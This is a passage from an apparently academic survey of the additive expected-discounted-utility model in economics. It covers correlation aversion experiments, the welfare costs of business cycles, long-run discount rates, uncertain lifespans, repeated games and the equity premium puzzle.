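The person in the second row gives too much weight to a small chance of the best outcome and too little to larger chances. Like the average subject in Rotterdam, she is almost indifferent between the repeated and independent plans but clearly prefers the offsetting one. The person in the third row likes the independent plan least, and the person in the last row likes it most. All of them have additive utility over time.

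Probability weighting does not explain the Danish results, however. Andersen and colleagues estimated that their subjects gave an even chance of the better path a weight of about 0.56. On its own, this makes the repeated lottery more attractive, so explaining the same choices requires more curvature in h, and the estimate of η rose from 0.32 to 0.47.

*Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) proposes attention as another explanation. In its theory, a person's weights on payments depend on how she shifts her attention among them. The theory can produce correlation aversion or its opposite, depending on the value of one parameter. It offers a possible mechanism for the earlier findings, but the paper reports no new experiment.

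### The dispute over risk and time preferences

Economists have also used dependence between dates to explain the results of an experiment that wasn't designed to study it. In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) had 80 undergraduates divide money between a sooner and a later payment. In one condition both payments were certain. In another, each had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, decided by separate draws.

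Under expected discounted utility, the best division of the money is the same whether both payments are certain or each is made with probability 1/2, because maximising ½u(c_0) + ½βu(c_1) is the same as maximising u(c_0) + βu(c_1). But subjects responded more strongly to the interest rate when payments were certain, and spread the money more evenly when payments were risky. Andreoni and Sprenger concluded that people have a direct preference for certainty.

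But splitting the money also diversifies the risk. Someone who puts everything on one date has a 50 per cent chance of getting nothing, while someone who splits it between two dates has only a 25 per cent chance. A correlation-averse person values this protection, but additive utility gives it no weight.

The journal published three comments in 2015, all under the title of the original article. Cheung (2015) ran a version in which a single lottery decided both payments, so that subjects received both or neither, and the effect fell by half. It disappeared when he used price lists, in which a subject chooses either the sooner or the later payment and cannot split the money. He attributes the result at least partly to diversification between dates in the working paper behind this comment, *On the Elicitation of Time Preference under Conditions of Risk* (Cheung 2013).

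Dependence can't be the whole explanation, because half of the effect remained when a single lottery determined both payments. The value of a division is then ½V(c_0, c_1) + ½V(0, 0), so the best division is the same as under certainty for every V, even if the probabilities are weighted. The remaining half could come from a preference for certainty or from something else that the single lottery did not remove.

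Epper and Fehr-Duda (2015) disputed the claim that probability weighting could not explain the results, showing that it can if people care about the risk of the two payments taken together. Miao and Zhong (2015) ran a new experiment with more kinds of risk, and the choices supported a separation between risk attitude and substitution over time rather than a preference for certainty. Andreoni and Sprenger (2015) replied that the comments reinforced their main point, that a person's dislike of risk doesn't measure her wish for smooth payments.

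A further comment, *Risk preferences may be time preferences*, argues that the results are fully consistent with expected discounted utility, and that Andreoni and Sprenger confused income with consumption. This distinction could explain the two patterns they observed. A person who can save and borrow freely should take payments that are certain at whichever date gives the higher present value, because she can arrange her consumption herself. If the payments are risky and independent, she has a reason to split them between dates, since this makes her total income safer.

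### Cash and consumption

The same argument, which is the best defence of the additive model, applies to the other experiments. Someone with additive utility over consumption can prefer offsetting cash payments because they make her total income certain. There are signs in the Singapore data that subjects cared mostly about the total. Lanier and colleagues found that when the price of a payment rose, subjects moved money mainly to the other date in the same state and much less to the other state. The median curvature parameter for substitution between dates was 0.1, where 0 would mean that, apart from discounting, a dollar in nine weeks is a perfect substitute for a dollar next week. Many subjects apparently wanted to win something whichever way the coin fell and did not much mind when.

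However, the defence cannot easily explain the size of the effect. Suppose a student has logarithmic utility and 1,000 euros to spend over the period. The repeated lottery in Rotterdam pays a total of 20 or 10 euros, and the offsetting one always pays 15. If she pooled this money with the rest of her budget, she would pay only about one cent to avoid the extra risk. The actual subjects valued the offsetting plan at over half a euro more than the repeated one. Explaining this requires assuming that they treated their winnings separately from the rest of their money, which makes the argument from saving and borrowing much weaker.

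Lanier and colleagues defend cash payments by citing Yoram Halevy, who points to evidence that people tend to spend modest gains soon after receiving them. Rohde and Yu note that pooling is less plausible when payments are 23 weeks apart, and they found about as much correlation aversion with that gap as with a gap of four weeks. Paying subjects in goods would be a more direct test. Andersen and colleagues describe an early experiment by Detlof von Winterfeldt (1980), in which 18 people chose between lotteries over gallons of petrol and pounds of minced beef. All but two disliked having good outcomes come together, but the lotteries varied the mix of goods rather than the dates.

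Rohde and Yu described the lotteries date by date to half of their subjects and as whole sequences of payments to the other half. The date-by-date description should encourage people to ignore dependence, but it did not change the average degree of correlation aversion. It did make subjects more risk averse.

Lanier and colleagues cite a 2017 study by James Andreoni, Paul Feldman and Charles Sprenger, which found some support for the view that an independent lottery at a later date does not change how people choose between lotteries at an earlier one. The additive model predicts this, but so does the exponential version of h, even though a person with that h dislikes the repeated plan. Under the exponential version, a later independent risk multiplies the value of every earlier lottery by the same positive number.

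A defender of additive utility can therefore accept that people hedge their winnings and still use it as an approximation for consumption, especially since roughly half of the Rotterdam students were either correlation neutral or correlation loving. The case is weaker for long-lasting risks. Someone who is nearly indifferent to whether two small prizes come together might still care a great deal about whether ten bad years do, and the experiments tested only gains, at two dates at most a year apart. Rohde and Yu list losses, more than two dates and payments other than money as open questions.

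## What the additive model implies when risk is modelled over time

Experiments on dependence have used small payments at two dates, but economists apply the additive model mainly to larger risks over longer periods, such as recessions, a century of economic growth and the length of a life. In each case the model gives a short formula that depends only on the distribution of outcomes at each date.

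### Why the model is easy to solve

Let W_t be the utility a person expects from date t onwards, given what she knows at that date. Because lifetime utility is a sum, it splits into a term for today and a term for everything later:

W_t = u(c_t) + β E_t[W_(t+1)],

where E_t is the expectation given her information at date t. Her past consumption doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only if it affected her wealth or tells her something about the future.

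Suppose consumption is 100 or 25 at each date, for ever, and stays at its present level from one date to the next with probability 0.9. Over just 40 dates there are about a trillion possible paths, and with an arbitrary utility function over paths one might need a separate number for each. With additive utility, two numbers are enough for an unlimited horizon. Let H be the value of starting at 100 and L the value of starting at 25. With square-root utility,

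H = 10 + β(0.9H + 0.1L),
L = 5 + β(0.1H + 0.9L).

With β = 0.95, H is 160.4 and L is 139.6.

Other models share some of this convenience. Kochov shows in *Stationary Cardinal Utility* (2015) that past consumption has no effect on the ranking of future plans in any stationary model, including Epstein's with its variable discount factor. The additive model also has very few parameters. Lucas notes in *Macroeconomic Priorities* (2003) that almost all work in macroeconomics and public finance uses power utility, which describes every household by a discount rate and a single γ. Epstein argued in 1992 that rival theories would have to be as powerful as expected utility for deriving predictions, and not only fit laboratory choices better.

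### The cost of recessions

In 1987 the American economist Robert Lucas used the additive model to ask how much people would gain if consumption grew smoothly instead of fluctuating around its trend. His 2003 lecture repeats the calculation. Consumption at date t is

c_t = A e^(μt) e^(−σ²/2) ε_t,

where μ is the growth rate and log ε_t is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². The factor e^(−σ²/2) keeps average consumption at A e^(μt) however large the fluctuations are. The cost of fluctuations is the number λ such that raising consumption by the proportion λ at every date and in every state would make the risky path as good as the smooth one.

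With power utility, the formula for the mean of a lognormal variable gives

E[u(c_t)] = u(A e^(μt)) × exp(−½γ(1−γ)σ²).

Raising consumption by the proportion λ multiplies the left side by (1+λ)^(1−γ). To bring it up to the utility of the smooth path, λ must satisfy

(1+λ)^(1−γ) = exp(½γ(1−γ)σ²), so λ ≈ ½γσ².

The same λ applies at every date, so it does not depend on β or the growth rate. In US data from 1947 to 2001, the standard deviation of log consumption around its trend was 0.032. With γ = 1, λ is 0.0005, or a twentieth of 1 per cent of consumption. Even with γ = 4, it is only 0.2 per cent. By comparison, Lucas estimated the gain from reducing inflation from 10 per cent to zero at 1 per cent of income. He concluded that better stabilisation policy could bring little further gain.

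In the additive model, the welfare loss from deviations of consumption from trend would be the same if they came in long booms and slumps, provided that consumption at each date kept the same marginal distribution.

The cost changes if the shocks accumulate, because consumption at distant dates then becomes more uncertain. For γ = 1, Barros, Gomes and Luduvice (2023), in *The Welfare Costs of Business Cycles Unveiled*, use the general formula

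ln(1+λ) = ½(1−β) Σ_t β^t σ_t²,

where σ_t² is the variance of log consumption at date t. The cost is half a weighted average of these variances. If every shock is permanent and has variance σ², then σ_t² = tσ², and the formula becomes ½σ²β/(1−β). With β = 0.98, a permanent shock costs 49 times as much as one of the same size that lasts a single year.

Comparing the models on actual data, however, requires estimating the size of the shocks separately for each model, because a random walk with fairly small annual shocks also wanders far from any trend line. *The Time-Series Properties of Aggregate Consumption* (Reis 2005) does this for US consumption from 1947 to 2003, and estimates the standard deviation of the shocks at 0.028 if they last one year and 0.011 if they are permanent. The table shows Reis's estimates of the cost as a percentage of consumption, for an interest rate 2 percentage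 points above the growth rate.

| Shocks to consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 3 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one year | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Permanent | 0.31 | 0.94 | 1.56 |
| Best-fitting process, with persistent growth | 0.47 | 1.43 | 2.47 |

The first row is clearly inconsistent with the data. Growth in one year tends to carry over into the next, which is why the costs in the last row are higher than those for a pure random walk. Reis concludes that the cost lies between 0.5 and 5 per cent of consumption, but he does not attribute all of it to business cycles, since the estimates include uncertainty about long-run growth.

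The cost of permanent shocks also depends on how much weight the person gives to distant dates, and in the additive model γ affects this weight. This was the point of Obstfeld (1994), in *Evaluating Risky Consumption Paths*. When consumption grows at rate g, a higher γ makes future risks count for less, because people will be richer and further consumption will be worth less to them. The weight on the next year is approximately

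Γ = β(1+g)^(1−γ),

and the cost of permanent shocks is approximately ½γσ²Γ/(1−Γ). With β = 0.98, growth of 2 per cent and σ = 0.011, the cost is 0.30 per cent at γ = 1, 0.30 per cent at γ = 2 and 0.29 per cent at γ = 4. Quadrupling the dislike of risk changes almost nothing, because the weight on the future falls at the same time.

Reis's costs rise with γ because he fixes the interest rate r rather than β. Without risk, the additive model implies that r = ρ + γg, where ρ is the discount rate. If g is 2 per cent and r is 4 per cent, γ = 5 requires ρ to be −6 per cent, so the person would value future utility more than present utility. Taking r as 5 per cent, Lucas uses the same equation to argue that γ can be at most 2.5. The upper end of Reis's range is therefore doubtful within the additive model, but his finding that long-lasting shocks cost several times more than brief ones also holds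 at γ = 1.

The estimated cost of fluctuations is higher when we account for existing policies, which Barros and colleagues note have already smoothed the consumption we observe. They estimate that fluctuations would cost 11 per cent of lifetime consumption without these policies and cost 1.8 per cent with them. The 11 per cent figure assumes that policy caused the whole fall in volatility after 1947, which may have had other causes.

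The other refinement allows for differences between households. Lucas describes a model by Kjetil Storesletten, Chris Telmer and Amir Yaron in which a recession makes lasting losses of earnings more likely for individual workers. The average gain from removing recessions is 0.6 per cent of consumption with γ = 2 and 2.5 per cent with γ = 4. Averaging over the population hides this risk because only a small fraction of workers suffer the losses. The risk still lowers expected utility in the additive model because it widens the spread of each worker's possible consumption at later dates.

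### Inequality between generations

The same formula can rank societies if families replace the states of the world. Suppose that in every generation half the families consume 100 and half consume 25. In one society each family always keeps its position, and in another a coin toss assigns positions anew in each generation. A planner who adds up square-root utility over families and generations is indifferent between the two, because average utility is 7.5 in every generation of both.

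Stanca finds a corresponding result for taxes. In his model, parents pass on some of their human capital (skills and education that raise earnings). With expected discounted utility, how much they pass on has little effect on the optimal progressivity of income tax. With correlation-averse preferences, when parents pass on more, it is optimal to redistribute considerably more from families that have long been rich to those that have long been poor.

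Additivity is easier to defend across generations than within one life, since nobody lives through all the generations of a poor family. Someone who thinks mobility matters in itself, perhaps because it is unfair for birth to determine so much, needs to give the planner a different objective.

### Asset prices

Suppose that a person can buy a small claim today that pays d_t at date t. Each unit costs her p times today's marginal utility, u'(c_0), and adds β^t E[u'(c_t) d_t] to her expected utility. At the market price she can gain nothing by buying a little more or less, so

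p = β^t E[u'(c_t) d_t] / u'(c_0).

The price of a claim depends on the joint distribution of its payoff and consumption at the date of payment. A claim that pays when consumption is low is expensive, because marginal utility is high then. Consumption at other future dates does not affect the price.

Suppose everyone consumes 100 today and 100 at date 1, and a coin tossed at date 1 decides whether everyone consumes 100 or 25 at date 2. Total consumption is fixed, so people as a group cannot save in response to the result. With square-root utility and β = 0.9, the prices today of claims to one dollar are as follows.

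| The claim pays one dollar | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| At date 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| At date 2 | 0.405 | 0.81 |

At date 2, a dollar is worth twice as much after tails, when people are poorer, as after heads. The two claims that pay at date 1 have the same price, although one pays after good news about the future and the other after bad news. People consume 100 at date 1 either way, so an extra dollar then adds the same utility in both cases.

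News about later consumption does move prices. A bond that pays a sure dollar at date 2 costs 1.215 today. At date 1 it is worth 0.90 after heads and 1.80 after tails, an average of 1.35. Its expected return over the first period is 1.35/1.215 − 1, or 11 per cent, the same as the return on a claim to a sure dollar at date 1. The longer bond is much riskier to hold over that period, but its holders earn no extra expected return.

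The general formula for the expected return on an asset with gross return R over one period, compared with the riskless return R_f, is

E[R] − R_f = −Cov(u'(c_1), R) / E[u'(c_1)].

In the additive model, a risk earns a premium only if it is related to consumption at the date when the return arrives. News about later growth therefore earns a premium only if current consumption tends to move with it. Under recursive utility, such news can earn a premium even if current consumption doesn't move.

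With logarithmic utility, a claim to all future consumption is worth the same multiple of current consumption whether people expect a boom or a collapse. A claim to all consumption at date t is worth β^t c_0, because the payoff c_t cancels against the marginal utility 1/c_t. Over an unlimited future, these claims add up to β/(1−β) times current consumption, or 49 times when β is 0.98.

With γ above 1, bad news about growth raises the value of the claim. If γ is 2 in the coin-toss example, marginal utility at date 2 is 16 times as high after tails as after heads. A claim to all consumption at date 2 is then worth 90 at date 1 after heads and 360 after tails, although it pays only a quarter as much after tails. After tails, people want to save so much for date 2, when consumption will be low, that they bid up any asset that pays then.

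### Long-term discount rates

A sure payment is the special case in which the payoff does not vary. The t-year discount rate r_t is the constant annual rate that gives the price of a sure dollar t years ahead, so e^(−r_t t) = β^t E[u'(c_t)]/u'(c_0). With power utility and ρ = −ln β,

r_t = ρ − (1/t) ln E[(c_t/c_0)^(−γ)].

Given consumption today, only the marginal distribution of consumption at date t enters. If the log of c_t/c_0 is normally distributed with mean m_t and variance s_t², the formula becomes

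r_t = ρ + γ m_t/t − ½γ² s_t²/t.

The middle term is there because people who expect to be richer value an extra dollar less. The last term lowers the rate because uncertainty makes a sure payment more valuable.

How the rate varies with t depends on how fast the variance grows. If annual growth rates are independent, the variance is proportional to t and the rate is the same at every horizon. If consumption only fluctuates around a fixed trend, the variance stops growing, so its effect per year shrinks and the rate rises towards ρ + γμ, where μ is trend growth. If growth is persistent, the variance at first grows faster than in proportion to t, so the rate falls with the horizon. When people remain uncertain about the growth rate itself, the rate can keep falling out to horizons of centuries.

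Suppose annual growth is either 1 or 3 per cent, with equal probability. In one economy a new coin toss determines growth each year, and in the other a single toss determines it for all years. With the single toss, the expectation in the formula is ½(e^(−0.01γt) + e^(−0.03γt)). The table gives discount rates in per cent for γ = 2 and ρ = 1 per cent.

| Years ahead | New toss every year | Single toss |
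|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

With the single toss, the long-term rate approaches 3 per cent, the rate that would apply if growth were certain to be slow. This is because sure payments in the distant future are worth most to people who turn out to be poor, and slow growth has a greater effect the longer it lasts. To prevent a million dollars of sure damage a hundred years from now, it is worth paying about 6,900 dollars today in the first economy and about 25,300 in the second, which has the single toss.

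The difference comes entirely from the marginal distribution of consumption a century ahead, which is much wider with the single toss.

Past data give little guidance on how quickly the rate should fall. One of Reis's models of US consumption has annual shocks of 1 per cent, and about a third of any surprise in growth carries over into the next year. With γ = 2, these estimates imply a very long-run rate only about 0.05 of a percentage point lower. A fall as large as the one in the table occurs only if the trend itself is uncertain, and 57 years of data are too few to show how uncertain we should be about the next two centuries.

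### The length of life

Most economists who model uncertain survival follow an article that Menahem Yaari published in 1965. A person gets period utility while she is alive and none afterwards. If s_t is the probability that she is alive at date t, the term for date t counts with probability s_t, and her expected utility is

Σ_t s_t β^t u(c_t).

Survival probabilities enter the additive model linearly, like any other probabilities. With constant consumption and no discounting, expected utility is u(c) times the expected number of periods a person lives. If u(c) is positive, she is indifferent between living 80 years for certain and an even chance of 60 or 100. *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice* (Bommier, 2006) describes this as a strong assumption of risk neutrality with respect to the length of life.

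Discounting makes her prefer the certain 80 years, but only because it reduces the value of the extra years at the end. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, she finds the gamble as good as living 76.1 years for certain. She is still risk neutral in discounted years. A more concave u would not change her choice, since it affects only how she values consumption while alive.

The level of u matters when the length of life is uncertain. Adding a constant to u changes no choice if lifespan is fixed, but if lifespan is uncertain, the constant adds utility for each period lived. Power utility with γ above 1 is negative at every level of consumption, so without such a constant a shorter life would always give higher utility. Bommier and Villeneuve (2004), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, avoid this by setting utility to zero at some low level of consumption.

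*Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models* (Bommier 2007) proposes an alternative that keeps expected utility but drops pure impatience. It applies Kihlstrom and Mirman's concave transformation φ to the undiscounted sum of period utilities. If φ is the logarithm and consumption is constant, an even chance of living 60 or 100 years is as good as living 77.5 years for certain.

Such a person is still impatient, because the risk of death gives her a reason to consume early. The worst outcome is a short life with little consumption, and consuming early protects her from it. Suppose that she lives through the first date for certain and survives to the second with probability 0.9, and that period utility is 10 at each date. With additive utility and no pure impatience, a little extra consumption at the second date is worth 0.9 times as much as at the first. With φ = ln, the ratio is

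(0.9 × 1/20) / (0.1 × 1/10 + 0.9 × 1/20) = 0.82.

An additive person with β = 0.909 would have the same ratio of 0.82, so we could not tell these two people apart by how they save. Bommier proves more generally that, for any given pattern of mortality, models without pure impatience can come arbitrarily close to any additive preferences with positive discount rates.

The two models give different results when mortality changes. If the chance of survival rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the additive person's ratio rises to 0.90 and the other person's to 0.98. Longer lives therefore make people much more patient in the second model, with larger effects on saving and interest rates. Researchers could distinguish the models using data from populations with different mortality, but Bommier wrote in 2007 that nobody had tested Yaari's model in this way.

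The choice also affects how governments compare programmes that save lives. With additive utility and constant consumption, the amount a person would pay to reduce her risk of death is proportional to her discounted remaining years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, someone with 60 years left would pay 1.85 times as much as someone with 20 years left. Bommier and Villeneuve show that if people are also averse to risk in the length of life, one must subtract this aversion from the discount rate. If the aversion is 3 percentage points, it cancels the discount rate, and the younger person would pay three times as much as the older one. In that case, the additive formula, which US agencies recommended for cost-benefit analysis when the paper was written, gives too little weight to the young.

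Bommier and Villeneuve compared the models with estimates of how much extra pay American workers of different ages require for dangerous jobs. With average discount rates of 3 to 7 per cent, the additive model explained at most 58 per cent of the variation with age. A model with risk aversion about lifespan and no pure impatience explained 89 to 96 per cent. Each model has one parameter for time or lifespan and one for the curvature of u, so the better fit isn't simply due to an extra parameter. But the evidence covers only workers, mostly in industry, and applying it to children or retired people relies on the model.

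Survey answers also count against neutrality about risk to the length of life. *Evidence on individual preferences for longevity risk* (2015) reports that roughly 75 per cent of respondents in a US panel were not neutral. The answers concerned hypothetical lives, so they are weaker evidence than real choices about risk.

### Repeated games

A repeated game is one that the same players play round after round. With additive utility and a common discount factor, a player's average payoff is

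(1−β) Σ_t β^t E[u(c_t)],

where u(c_t) is her payoff in round t. This is a weighted average of her expected payoffs in the separate rounds. Any combination of payoffs that the players can reach over many rounds is therefore an average of combinations they could reach in one round, and a lottery in a single round would give them the same expected payoffs.

Suppose that two players must agree on one of two outcomes in each round. One outcome gives the first player 10 and the second player 5, and the other gives them 5 and 10. Over two rounds without discounting, they could take turns or let a single coin toss decide the outcome for both rounds. Taking turns gives each player a total of 15 for certain, while the single toss gives each 20 or 10 with equal probability. With additive utility, each player is indifferent between the two arrangements.

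If both players instead maximise the expected logarithm of their totals, the single toss is worth only 14.1 to each of them. Both gain by taking turns, which a one-round game doesn't allow. Kochov and Song (2020) state in *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting* that there are no gains from trade between rounds in symmetric games with standard additive preferences, and that the set of payoffs, suitably scaled, is the same as in a single round.

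In *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility* (Kochov and Song, 2023), players can gain from trade between rounds for two reasons. They may want to hedge, as in the example, and their impatience may vary with how much they consume, so that one player values early payoffs more than the other does.

The set of outcomes that players can sustain may nevertheless shrink. A folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than her security level, the payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. With additive utility, a player can accept payoffs below this level for a few rounds if she expects high enough payoffs later to make up for them.

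Players who prefer their payoffs to be positively correlated across rounds lose something whenever later gains offset earlier losses. But without such offsetting, a player who starts badly may expect less from continuing than she can guarantee herself, and she will abandon the arrangement. Kochov and Song show that, with these preferences, many efficient outcomes cannot be sustained, however patient the players are. They also prove a folk theorem, which shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain an arrangement if, as play proceeds, it always leaves each player with at least what she can guarantee herself.

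## One curvature for two attitudes: the objection from risk aversion and substitution

In the additive model, the curvature of the utility function determines both a person's dislike of gambles and her dislike of uneven consumption paths. Economists have objected since the 1970s that these are separate tastes, and evidence on consumption and asset returns has strengthened the objection.

### Why the elasticity is 1/γ

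With power utility and no risk, optimal consumption satisfies c_1/c_0 = (β(1 + r))^(1/γ), so the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 1/γ, the reciprocal of relative risk aversion.

Around a constant consumption path, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is the reciprocal of relative risk aversion for any smooth u, not just the power function. A 1 per cent rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by −c u''(c)/u'(c) per cent, which is relative risk aversion by definition. When the interest rate rises, the person lets later consumption grow until marginal utility has fallen enough to offset the extra return, so the faster marginal utility falls, the less consumption has to grow.

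This relation comes from using the same function to average over states and to add over dates, not from observing people. Suppose a person is indifferent between a sure 27 a day and an even chance of 100 or 25, which means that her γ is 10. Then ½u(100) + ½u(25) = u(27), and doubling both sides gives u(100) + u(25) = 2u(27). If she doesn't discount, she must also be willing to exchange a sure 100 at the first date and 25 at the second for 27 at both, although her total falls from 125 to 54. Someone very cautious about gambles could easily refuse that exchange.

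Weil (1989), in *The Equity Premium Puzzle and the Risk-Free Rate Puzzle*, calls the relation a restriction on tastes "devoid of any theoretical rationale". That goes too far, because the relation follows from expected utility and additivity over dates. But the case for additivity over dates is weak, so the case for the relation is weak too.

### A gamble at one date or at every date

The relation is closely connected with indifference to dependence. Suppose γ is 2 and a coin toss will raise or lower consumption by 20 per cent. If the toss affects only one date, the person would give up 4 per cent of that date's consumption to avoid it. If a single toss affects every date, the common factor 1 + ε comes out of the sum:

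E[Σ_t β^t u(c_t(1 + ε))] = E[(1 + ε)^(1−γ)] × Σ_t β^t u(c_t).

The expectation on the right is the same as for a single date, so she would give up 4 per cent of consumption at every date, however many dates there are. For small gambles, Van den Heuvel shows that this proportion is approximately γ/2 times the variance of ε.

A permanent gamble is an extreme case of positive dependence, since a bad outcome at one date means a bad outcome at every other. Under additive utility, fifty bad years count as fifty separate losses, with no extra loss because they occur together. If the repetition did carry extra weight, the person would dislike permanent gambles more than her taste for smooth consumption implies. Bommier's relation shows more generally that, at constant consumption, risk aversion can exceed the inverse of the elasticity of substitution only if the person is correlation averse. So within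 expected utility, separating the two attitudes requires giving up indifference to dependence, as Kihlstrom and Mirman do by taking a concave function of lifetime utility.

### What happens when γ rises

A modeller who raises γ to see how greater risk aversion affects saving also lowers the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a person who does not discount divides 100 between consuming now and investing for a second date. The investment doubles or halves with equal probability. She invests 52.9 if γ is 1/2 and 52.8 if γ is 2, so it looks as if risk aversion hardly matters.

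The two-date version of Selden's formula uses one function for certainty equivalents and another for adding over dates, so risk aversion and willingness to substitute consumption between dates can vary separately. The table shows how much the consumer invests.

| Relative risk aversion | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 52.9 | 48.5 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 52.8 |

Greater risk aversion lowers the sure return she considers as good as the investment from 1.125 to 0.8 per unit invested. With an elasticity of 2, she responds to the poorer return by investing much less, whereas with an elasticity of 1/2 she invests more, because she is more concerned to provide for the second date. The additive model can produce only the top-left and bottom-right cells, where two large effects happen to cancel, so neither is visible. Similarly, quadrupling γ changed almost nothing in Obstfeld's calculation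 of the cost of permanent shocks.

According to Epstein, Lucas noticed the problem in 1978 while trying to understand what determines asset prices. Epstein objects that the effects of greater risk aversion have no clear interpretation in the additive model. Chew and Epstein (1990), in *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework*, express this objection using Kihlstrom and Mirman's condition that we should compare two people's risk aversion only if they rank sure consumption paths the same way, which two people with different additive preferences never do.

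This doesn't show that the relation is false. People who dislike risk may also dislike uneven consumption, perhaps because they dislike change of any kind. Epstein mentions this conjecture and replies that nobody can test it with a model that assumes it. He adds that the additive model requires far more than a tendency for the two attitudes to go together, because it fixes the exact numerical relation between them.

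### Two ways of estimating γ

Asset returns offer a test, because γ affects them in more than one way. Suppose that consumption growth and asset returns are lognormal. For an asset with gross return R, the condition 1 = E[β(c_1/c_0)^(−γ) R] becomes

ln E[R] = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² + γ Cov(ln(c_1/c_0), ln R),

where ρ is the rate of time preference, −ln β, and g and σ² are the mean and variance of log consumption growth. The first three terms are the riskless interest rate, in which γg is about substitution and −½γ²σ² reflects precautionary saving. The covariance term is about risk aversion.

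One can therefore estimate γ from how a single asset's expected return moves with expected consumption growth over time, or from how average returns differ across assets with different covariances. If the additive model is right, the two estimates should agree.

Hansen and Singleton (1983), in *Stochastic Consumption, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Asset Returns*, estimated the model on postwar US data. When they used predictable movements over time, they found a γ of about 1. When they compared stocks with bonds without using predictable movements, the estimate was very large but very imprecise, as Cochrane (2008) recounts in *Financial Markets and the Real Economy*. Hansen and Singleton rejected the model in statistical tests that combined several assets.

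Hall (1988), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption*, suggested that the rejection may have occurred because the elasticity is not the reciprocal of risk aversion. He also argued that the elasticity is much lower than Hansen and Singleton's estimates imply. He regressed consumption growth on the expected real interest rate, so that the slope estimates the elasticity. He first looked at five-year averages between 1921 and 1983. The real return on Treasury bills ranged from about −5 to 5 per cent, while consumption growth mostly stayed a little below 3 per cent a year. With an elasticity of 1, a 10-point difference in the interest rate should go with a 10-point difference in growth.

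| Hall's data | Estimated elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of expected returns on stocks | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Surveys of expected returns on Treasury bills | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Annual data on Treasury bills, 1924–40 and 1950–83 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Monthly data, 1959–78, with a method like Hansen and Singleton's | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Monthly data, 1959–83, with Hall's corrections | −0.03 | 0.38 |

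The corrections matter because published consumption is an average over a month or a year. Averaging makes consecutive changes in consumption depend partly on the same news, so the latest change is not a valid predictor for the estimation. Hall concluded that the elasticity is unlikely to be much above 0.1 and may be zero. In the additive model, that would make γ at least about 10 and possibly infinite. He thought so high a γ was incompatible with people's evident willingness to take risks, and declined to draw conclusions about risk aversion from his results.

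His conclusion is stronger than some of his estimates support. The corrected monthly estimate for Treasury bills has a standard error of 0.38, so an elasticity of 0.5 is well within its margin of error. The precise evidence for a value near zero comes mainly from the stock market, where expected returns are hard to measure.

Later research has not settled the size of the elasticity. Tomas Havranek, Roman Horvath and co-authors pooled 169 published studies and found a mean of 0.5, with substantial differences between countries. The true average could be lower if researchers tend not to publish negative estimates, which make no economic sense. *A Tax-Based Estimate of the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* calls the results of studies like Hall's very mixed. It suggests that whatever moves interest rates over time may also affect consumption directly, and it uses differences in taxes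 instead.

An elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to a γ of 2 in the additive model, which is a moderate degree of risk aversion. So estimates of the elasticity alone do not refute the model. The difficulty comes from combining them with stock returns.

### The equity premium and the risk-free rate

Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, found that stocks in the United States returned an average of 6.98 per cent a year after inflation from 1889 to 1978, while short-term debt returned 0.80 per cent, an equity premium of 6.18 percentage points. Consumption per person grew by an average of 1.83 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 3.57 per cent.

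They then built an artificial economy with one representative household and one stock, whose dividends equal the household's consumption. Each year consumption either grows by 5.4 per cent or falls by 1.8 per cent, and the probability that one year's outcome repeats the last is 0.43. These numbers match the average and variability of actual consumption growth, and its slight tendency to reverse from one year to the next. Mehra and Prescott tried every γ up to 10 and every β between 0 and 1, and kept the cases with an interest rate between 0 and 4 per cent. The largest premium among these was 0.35 per cent.

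If consumption growth is lognormal and independent from year to year, the return on a claim to all future consumption has a covariance of σ² with that growth, so its premium is γσ². With γ = 10, mean growth of 1.8 per cent and a standard deviation of 3.6 per cent, the growth term adds 18 per cent to the interest rate and the precautionary term subtracts 6.5 per cent. The interest rate is then about 11.5 per cent plus the rate of time preference, while the premium is only 1.3 per cent.

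| γ | Elasticity | Interest rate, before adding ρ (%) | Premium (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 11.5 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1/20 | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| 48 | 1/48 | −62.9 | 6.2 |
| US data, 1889–1978 | | 0.8 (including ρ) | 6.2 |

A γ of 48 would produce the right premium but an absurd interest rate. At some γ below 28, the growth and precautionary terms nearly cancel and the interest rate is about right. But with γ near 28, a rise of one percentage point in expected growth would raise the interest rate by about 28 points. Mehra and Prescott limited γ to 10 for a similar reason. They argued that when γ is large, small changes in the consumption process can produce almost any pair of returns.

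Such values of γ are also hard to believe as descriptions of people. Epstein considers someone with 75,000 dollars who faces an even chance of winning or losing 25,000. With γ = 30, she would pay 23,791 dollars to avoid the gamble, nearly as much as she could lose. With γ = 10, she would pay about 21,000.

Actual stock returns vary much more than returns on a claim to consumption, but using the covariance of actual returns with consumption doesn't remove the problem. Cochrane calculates from postwar data that γ would have to be about 33 even if stock returns and consumption growth were perfectly correlated. The measured correlation is 0.2 in quarterly data, which raises the required γ to 165. The highest correlation he finds for any definition of consumption is 0.41, which still requires a γ of 80.

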